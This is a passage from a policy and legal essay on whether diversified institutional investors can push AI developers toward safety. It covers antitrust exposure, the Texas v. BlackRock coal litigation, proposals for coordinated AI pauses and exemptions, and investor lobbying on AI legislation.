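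If this rule applied to AI developers, BlackRock would have to sell most of its shares, pick one developer or keep quiet. Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5% of the average company, would face the same choice. Smaller pension funds could keep their shares and their say, but they would have little influence unless they worked together. If fifty diversified investors each owned 1% of every developer and founders owned the rest, λ would be only 0.02. The rule would remove most of the power that universal owner theory relies on, whether investors used it to raise prices or to make AI safer.

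### Can the law separate safety from market power?

Gordon (2022) argues in *Systemic Stewardship* that the common ownership critique doesn't apply to the proposal he makes there. Critics of common ownership say shareholders gain because customers pay more. But investors who reduce systematic risk gain by avoiding damage to the whole economy, which would also hurt workers and consumers.

One objection is that an asset manager that can get every AI developer to accept outside testing might use the same power to get them to raise their prices. Outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing, because investors apply much of their pressure in private meetings.

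Whether the developers would profit can help distinguish a safety effort from a cartel. The safety measure in the earlier example costs a developer $20 billion and saves other companies $50 billion, so investors who support it can't be trying to raise the developer's profits. A joint slowdown is harder to classify. In Gan's model, it makes a catastrophe less likely and the developers better off, but customers wait longer for better products. A universal owner could support a slowdown for Gordon's reason, but an investor who wanted a cartel would support it too.

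### What the law forbids

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, one of the two American statutes that matter most, forbids buying shares in a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It can also apply to how an investor uses shares it already owns. It exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition substantially. A very large investor could violate Section 7 alone, because the section doesn't require an agreement between investors.

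Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

Anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can generally sue for three times the loss, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. If a coalition of investors illegally slowed AI development and cost customers $1 billion, the customers could in principle collect $3 billion from a single pension fund. A fund with 0.1% of every company expected to gain $3 million from the safety campaign described earlier, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the $3 billion would cancel its gain.

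### The coal case

The most important test of these rules for investors is a lawsuit that eleven states, led by Texas, filed against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The states accused the three managers of using their shares in American coal producers to reduce output. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, they cited the managers' votes and their membership of Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. The states asked for damages and a court order that could require the managers to sell shares.

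Two more states later joined. In May 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a statement supporting the states. In June, Judge Jeremy Kernodle asked both sides whether pressing companies for more detailed climate disclosures was enough to keep the case going, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

On August 1 he let the antitrust claims proceed. The claims only had to be plausible at this stage, and the states still have to prove them. The three managers together owned roughly 24% to 34% of each of nine coal companies, with two exceptions, which made it plausible that the managers could influence the companies, MLex reported. He held that the managers did not at this point qualify for the passive-investor exemption, because the states had given dozens of examples of pressure, including votes against directors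 whose companies disclosed too little about climate risk.

Kernodle also found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The managers had joined a climate initiative in the same period, and he counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as further evidence that they were working together. The managers compared the initiatives to trade associations, which companies may lawfully join, but he thought members' commitments went too far for the comparison to hold. The states had also plausibly alleged that coal output fell and prices rose in some markets between 2019 and 2022.

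BlackRock answered in September 2025 that coal output had fallen because demand from power stations had fallen. This defence is serious because power stations had been using less coal for years before the climate initiatives existed. The states will need to show that output would have been higher without the managers' pressure.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. That is about as much as it would earn in extra fees over 12 years from securing the AI safety measure in the earlier example. It also accepted five years of "Passivity Commitments". When Vanguard votes or meets companies, its only aim must be the best long-term returns for investors in each fund. It can't join any organisation that advocates specific output targets, urge a company to cut carbon emissions, or threaten to sell shares to change a company's behaviour.

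Vanguard could still vote for AI safety under those terms. If outside testing at one developer protects the other companies in a whole-market fund, that fund's investors should earn better long-term returns. But Vanguard couldn't join a coalition that wanted to cap the number of models developers release, because the cap would probably count as an output target.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). In March they asked the judge to remove claims on behalf of people who bought electricity rather than coal, arguing that the link between their investments and household bills was too indirect. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026).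 The two managers repeated their argument in May, and the Climate Litigation Database still listed no ruling on it in September. Even if they win this point, the main question of whether they illegally reduced coal output will remain.

### A defence of investor alliances

In the *Washington University Law Review*, Amelia Miazad argues that investor climate alliances are consistent with antitrust law because they benefit consumers. Climate change will make many goods scarcer and more expensive, so investors who work together to limit it protect the consumers antitrust law is meant to serve.

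Miazad draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources. Fishers who share polluted water can't solve the pollution problem separately, but they often agree on rules if they can talk to one another. Miazad thinks diversified investors are in a similar position. She also stresses how loose Climate Action 100+ is. Most of its members are public pension funds, many hold their own talks with companies, and the alliance flags important shareholder proposals without telling members how to vote.

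That structure helps show that members did not agree on a common plan. Kernodle's ruling suggests it might not be enough, because he gave more weight to members' public commitments.

Her point about consumers has a different weakness. Coal and electricity buyers would pay higher prices now, while the benefits of less warming would go to people all over the world for decades. American courts are reluctant to accept benefits elsewhere as an excuse for harm in one market. Britain's competition authority is more flexible, and since 2023 its guidance has let companies that agree on measures against climate change count the benefits to all British consumers. The guidance does not extend this treatment to agreements on AI safety.

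The people who benefit and the people who pay overlap more for AI than for coal. A bank that buys AI tools could pay more for them because of a slowdown, but it would also be less likely to suffer an AI-assisted attack. A court might find this argument more persuasive than the one about coal, but it would still have to accept that avoiding a catastrophe counts as a benefit under antitrust law.

### Sorting demands on AI developers

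No court has ruled on investor pressure over AI safety. The coal case and legal writing about agreements between developers still give a rough order of risk:

| Demand | Do investors agree with one another? | Does it limit what developers produce? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes for outside testing | No | Hardly | Low |
| A shared disclosure standard | Yes | No, unless rivals learn each other's plans | Low to moderate |
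| A joint call for the same safety rule | Yes | Depends on the rule | Moderate to high |
| An agreed limit on training or release | Yes | Yes | Very high |

If each fund decides for itself to vote for outside testing at Microsoft, there is no agreement for section 1 to forbid. Section 7 could still apply to the largest managers, but testing is unlikely to reduce competition much. It may help developers sell more, since a bank is more likely to buy a model that an independent tester has checked. Funds should record their own reasons for voting, because Kernodle was willing to infer an agreement partly from similar behaviour and shared beliefs.

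**Shared disclosure.** Investors could agree on a common form for reporting serious incidents or naming outside evaluators. The antitrust risk grows if the form covers future plans. The states in the coal case allege that the managers agreed to press producers to disclose future output, which could help rivals hold back production together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can pace themselves more easily if they know how far their rivals have got. This gives investors a reason to ask about unreleased AI models, but it would also worry an antitrust lawyer.

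An independent body could collect the sensitive details and publish a summary. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks developers need such a go-between to exchange safety information, because sharing it directly risks breaking antitrust law.

Investors who sign a letter asking every developer for the same rule have plainly agreed on something, so the antitrust question is whether the rule restrains competition. Asking developers to publish the audits that the White House Accord already requires should be fairly safe. It is riskier to ask that no developer release a model without an auditor's approval, because the auditor could then keep a product off the market.

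Investors' legal risk also depends on how they make the request. If a fund tells Google that it will press Microsoft for the same delay, and tells Microsoft the same about Google, it is helping two rivals coordinate. A court could treat the fund as the organiser of an agreement between them, even though it doesn't sell AI. Founder control gives investors some protection, since plaintiffs would struggle to show that a pension fund forced Meta to act. Investors have more influence at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and therefore face more legal risk there.

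### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

Nicholas Felstead, a researcher on AI and antitrust law, explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a pause agreed between developers looks like a limit on output, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn these limits per se. An investor coalition that organised the pause would face the same objection.

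The antitrust risk of a joint pause in AI development depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is fixed. The legal risk is low if each company makes its own decision under public pressure, and much higher if the companies make a formal agreement. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

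Developers trust a pause more if it has clear triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating, but those features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A safety motive may not protect investors who act together from an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so defendants couldn't argue that their own industry would be safer without it.

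Felstead thinks AI might be different, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might also be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test than to a general slowdown. But he doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, particularly since state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

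On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust lawsuit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

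The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. To win, they would have to prove an agreement, since companies may independently reach the same view and say so in public. Still, the evidence is similar to that in the coal case, which matters to investors who form coalitions. Publishing members' pledges makes it easier to hold them to their promises, but it also makes them easier to sue.

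### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

Another article by Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), surveys ways to make cooperation legally safer. According to Felstead, a statute for joint research already guarantees qualifying projects a rule-of-reason analysis and limits damages to the actual loss. It could cover joint safety testing, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

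In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew federal guidelines from 2000 that described which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. In February 2026 they asked for public comments by April 24 on a replacement (DLA Piper, 2026). Several organisations asked the agencies to protect AI safety work, including the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wanted a safe harbor. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security when a bill on the subject appeared in July.

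Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced that bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with two House members on July 23. It would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or coordinate delays to address them, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the sponsors on the bill. The risks include AI-assisted weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off.

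Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. A court could still stop them if their plan was likely to increase the danger. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced and had gone no further by August, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

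AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

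Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition, because if they did, courts might have to consider every other social goal too. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

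Guidance would help investors less than developers unless it explicitly covered shareholders. It also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state officials, and states brought the coal case.

The congressional proposals might help investors more, but universal owners might not meet one of their conditions. Representative Bob Latta, one of the bill's House sponsors, also offered a similar exemption as an amendment to another bill. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, the exemption covers "non-Federal entities", which would seem to include pension funds, but only if they coordinate for the exclusive purpose of reducing AI security risks. A universal owner wants to reduce those risks to protect its returns, and American law requires the trustees of private pension plans to act only for their members' financial benefit. A judge might decide that reducing the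 risks was still the purpose and higher returns only the reason for it, but cautious trustees would want Congress to settle that question before they joined.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring with one another, and neither are the investors who want them to obey it.

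## Pressing governments instead of companies

Universal owners can lobby legislators for a law like the one Felstead prefers. In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* (2023), law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that lobbying is the most useful thing large investors can do about a market-wide risk. They write about carbon emissions, and by universal owners they mostly mean asset managers.

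### The case against directing companies

Their first argument is about incentives. Managers sell ESG funds by promising savers that they can do good without giving up returns. The promise is hard to keep when a polluting industry does well. In 2022 oil and gas shares rose 57% while the S&P 500 fell 19%, so a fund that had sold its oil and gas shares beforehand would have lagged the index.

Goshen and Hamdani think this leads managers to prefer oil companies that add a wind or solar business to ones that split in two. A fund can hold the combined company and call it clean, but after a split it would have to sell the oil half. Managers may therefore oppose a split even when it would be better for investors and the climate.

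The second argument is that managers with thousands of companies lack the competence to direct emissions cuts. They can set one rule for every company, such as a 10% cut every year, but cutting emissions well takes a separate plan for each company and somebody willing to fight its board over it. If ExxonMobil pumped less oil to comply with such a rule, privately held producers might pump more, or higher prices might make coal and tar sands more attractive. United Airlines has no electric planes, so it would have to cut flights, and some passengers would drive instead.

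Goshen and Hamdani don't expect anyone else to do this. Like Coffee, they think activist hedge funds won't lead such campaigns, and they add that climate campaigners lack money. Coalitions could pay for the research, but any plan must be backed by the threat of a contested board election, which their members are in no position to start. They conclude that stewardship is "a very poor substitute for environmental regulation" and recommend a carbon tax, which would let each company find its own cheapest way to cut emissions.

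They think large investors are much better at politics. By their count, American institutional investors gave $50.5 million to campaigns in the 2006 election cycle and $152.6 million to congressional campaigns in the 2020 cycle. BlackRock never spent more than $180,000 a year on lobbying before 2009, but it has spent at least $2.2 million every year since 2011. In 2013, a Treasury office reported on whether asset managers threatened financial stability. BlackRock gave more than $46,000 to Senator Mark Warner's campaign in the months around the report, and Warner then questioned Treasury officials about the report.

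This is good evidence that managers can get policymakers to listen when their own business is at stake. It doesn't show that the money changed Warner's mind, or that managers could win a law that costs other industries money. Blocking a rule is also usually easier than passing one. Asset owners have mostly not tried to press governments on climate change. InfluenceMap's *Institutional Asset Owners Found to be Underutilizing Stewardship and Advocacy Opportunities* assessed 30 of them and found that most neglected climate policy, although 22 had promised to reach net-zero emissions.

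In the published version of their article, Goshen and Hamdani (2025) make a more modest suggestion, that universal owners "nudge" legislation forward by making sure companies' lobbying matches their environmental pledges.

### From carbon to AI

The argument about incentives applies less to a pension fund, which has no ESG funds to sell, than it would to a manager selling a "responsible AI" fund. Leaving out the fastest-growing developers could hurt the fund's returns, so the manager would be tempted to treat a developer's published safety principles as reason enough to keep its shares.

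Investor competence is a different problem in AI, because a large investor could hire experts to study each of the few leading developers. But a developer can refuse to show shareholders its unreleased models, whereas a law can give inspectors access to them and punish a company that misleads inspectors.

A law also removes the penalty for going first, which Kahan and Rock raise as a problem with pressing single companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as facing this problem and reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first of them to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than one developer's restraint does.

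Pressing governments would also reduce several legal problems. Directors don't breach their duty to shareholders by obeying a safety law, even if compliance is expensive. Investors wouldn't have to agree on what to demand from rival companies. They could also lobby together, because American courts have generally held since the 1960s that joint requests to government don't break antitrust law.

AI has no good equivalent of a carbon tax, because nobody can measure catastrophic risk the way they measure carbon emissions. The closest policy is liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause. But a developer worth $1 trillion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay for only about half of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Lawmakers would also need to set rules on testing or the pace of development.

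Lobbying could also be a good investment. Suppose a law required five developers to each adopt the earlier $20 billion safety measure, and the benefit to other companies rose fivefold, to $250 billion. The net gain would be $150 billion. A $30 million lobbying campaign that made the law two percentage points more likely would be worth $3 billion to all investors together, the same as the earlier campaign at a single company with a 10% chance of success. As with company campaigns, though, each fund would be tempted to let others pay.

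### Whether company pressure helps or hinders a law

Many investors think that pressing companies and pressing governments reinforce each other. In Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*, Marisa Hall of the non-profit Thinking Ahead Institute expects a "multiplier effect" from working with both at once. Gosling also recommends doing both, as long as the goals are realistic. Docherty (2024), in *Universal ownership*, finds that pressing companies alone cannot decarbonise markets, and urges universal owners to work with governments and counter corporate lobbying on climate.

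Investor pressure on AI companies could make legislation easier to pass. If investors persuaded Microsoft to let outsiders test its models, Microsoft might support a law requiring such tests, because the law would cost it little and would bind its rivals. Legislators could copy a test that had already worked. But developers can point to voluntary promises, such as those in the White House Accord, as a reason not to legislate.

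Roe (2025) is more pessimistic about shareholder pressure. *Why shareholder-driven corporate social responsibility failed* summarises Roe's argument that the political forces that block regulation also dismantle private initiatives, as BlackRock's conflict with Texas showed, so only direct political action can change the system. If that is right, investors can't get around a hostile government by pressing companies. But the same government would also resist their lobbying for a law.

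Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, draws the opposite conclusion in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Nepal News, 2026). He thinks rival governments won't agree on AI rules, so sovereign funds, public pension funds and endowments, which manage more than $75 trillion, should act in their place. They would make access to their money conditional on standards such as independent safety audits, and a neutral non-profit organisation would collect and publish the results.

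Friedman says this plan carries no antitrust risk. That seems too confident after the coal case, because members would agree on conditions for funding. The Sullivan Principles of 1977, one of his precedents, also raise doubts. They set standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa, but Leon Sullivan, who wrote them, renounced them ten years later and called for a total boycott. The shared data could still be valuable, because lawmakers need it too.

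### What investors have asked governments for

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the investor network PRI, report that investors were largely absent from the stage during the two-day event. Yet at a PRI event in London, 66% of those polled thought AI risk had at least as much downside potential over the next five years as climate risk. They had chosen to attend a responsible investment event, so other investors may be less worried.

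Policymakers in Geneva mostly asked for better evidence. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams think investors can supply some, because they see where AI begins to cost companies money. Such evidence would help with cyberattacks and faulty products, but by the time a loss of control over AI showed up in company accounts, it could be too late for a law to help. PRI is still exploring how to support members who want to work on AI policy.

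In February 2023, 149 investors with $1.66 trillion spoke up on the draft EU AI Act by signing the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023). They wanted companies to assess how AI systems affect human rights and publish the results. They also wanted bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public places, and a way for victims to complain and obtain a remedy. Many of the signatories were Swiss pension funds and religious orders, and none of the three biggest American asset managers signed. The statement doesn't mention loss of control or other catastrophic risks.

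A much larger group, EFAMA, later supported a delay. It represents Europe's asset management industry, which manages about €33 trillion. EFAMA's *Digital Omnibus* welcomed a proposal to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2, 2027, and suggested making that date fixed. It also welcomed the end of companies' binding duty to train their staff in AI. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from civil-society groups, had opposed any delay. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

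EFAMA's position shows that fund managers may put their own compliance costs first when they lobby together on AI. It doesn't show that they want developers to take more risks, because EFAMA was lobbying mainly for companies that use AI, and the high-risk duties cover uses such as hiring rather than the training of frontier models.

Groups other than investors have led some of the American campaigns. More than 250 organisations asked Congress not to ban state AI laws. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress*, which announced the request, highlights parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and educators, but not investors. A universal owner could have added the financial argument that a ban without a federal replacement would leave its other companies less protected. It could also make a financial argument for developer liability, since its banks and power companies would be among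 those compensated after an accident.

### Asking companies about their own lobbying

Universal owners already pay for lobbying on AI through the companies they own. MediaPost's *Meta To Invest Millions In Pro-AI Silicon Valley Super PAC* reports that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on a group backing California candidates who favour "AI innovation over stringent regulation". An investor that owns 1.5% of Meta bears $300,000 of every $20 million the company spends this way. According to Common Dreams, Leading the Future, a similar group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, pledged at least $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. The group wants one set of AI rules for the whole country.

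A strict national rule could be good for safety, so shareholders shouldn't treat all such spending as harmful. They could ask each company which AI laws it supports or opposes, including through trade associations and campaign groups, and whether those positions match its public statements on safety. Meta's *Political engagement* page already lists campaign contributions and links to lobbying filings, so asking Meta only for totals would add little.

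Alphabet's shareholders have voted on proposals about its lobbying, but not on its lobbying over AI rules. TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-Elect Entire Board* reports that a 2025 proposal about lobbying on child safety won 655 million votes, with 11.8 billion against. That is about 5%, or roughly 16% of the votes not cast by the founders, if the founders cast as many votes as they did in 2026. A request for a yearly report on all of Alphabet's lobbying won 17.85% at another meeting, according to PRI's *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

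None of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 was about lobbying. Meta also had ten, on subjects ranging from AI training data to visas, and Barchart's list of them includes none on political spending. So Meta's shareholders did not vote on its election spending in the year of the midterms.

This seems like a missed opportunity, because a proposal on lobbying avoids some of the problems with other safety demands. The company wouldn't have to slow down, and a fund can file the proposal alone. It can also appeal to investors who own only that company. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in November that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups had done well, so shareholders could reasonably ask what their money had achieved. A proposal would have the best chance at companies without a controlling founder.

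### Whose politics, and how soon

Investors who lobby on AI may not ask for more safety. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) says universal owners should help shape public policy and names AI as a priority, but it focuses on privacy, jobs and innovation rather than catastrophe. A fund that expects large gains from AI might prefer lighter rules. Before a pension fund joins a lobbying campaign, its trustees should decide which rules they want and publish their position so that members can object.

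Savers have even less say over an asset manager's politics. In May 2026 a conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, accused BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using retirement savings to promote ESG causes, according to the Washington Examiner's *BlackRock and other firms ‘weaponized’ retirement portfolios to push ESG, watchdog says* (2026). Shareholder votes in general raise a similar worry. ECGI's *When Democracies Collide* explains that votes follow share ownership and so favour the wealthy, whose wishes may differ from those of most citizens.

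Lobbying for a law is easier to defend than imposing a policy through private meetings with companies, because legislators debate laws in public and can be voted out. But it may leave managers more exposed to politicians. Hamdani (2026), in *Asset Manager Capture*, warns that governments can pressure large managers to use their influence over companies for the government's ends. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Asset Managers, Presidential Power, and the Risk of Reverse Capture* adds that managers who give in to avoid unfavourable regulation put their own interests ahead of their investors'. An administration that wanted faster AI development could pressure BlackRock to support it. Pension funds that lobby directly would avoid some of this danger, though public funds answer to politicians too.

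Laws may also arrive too late. The AI Act's high-risk duties will start nearly five years after the investors' statement on the Act, far longer than the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario. The next UN dialogue is in May 2027, and the United States opposes central UN control of AI. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have asked developers to agree on a pace among themselves, with independent checks, while governments catch up. Such an agreement would bring back the antitrust problem that a law avoids.

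A worldwide agreement may not be necessary to cover most of the industry. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has most of the rest. A federal law could therefore reach much of the world's frontier development, though Chinese developers could continue. According to Transformer, strong American legislation became much more likely after the midterms, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Universal owners that want to influence the legislation would have to start before the new Congress writes its bills in 2027, and most have not yet said what they want.
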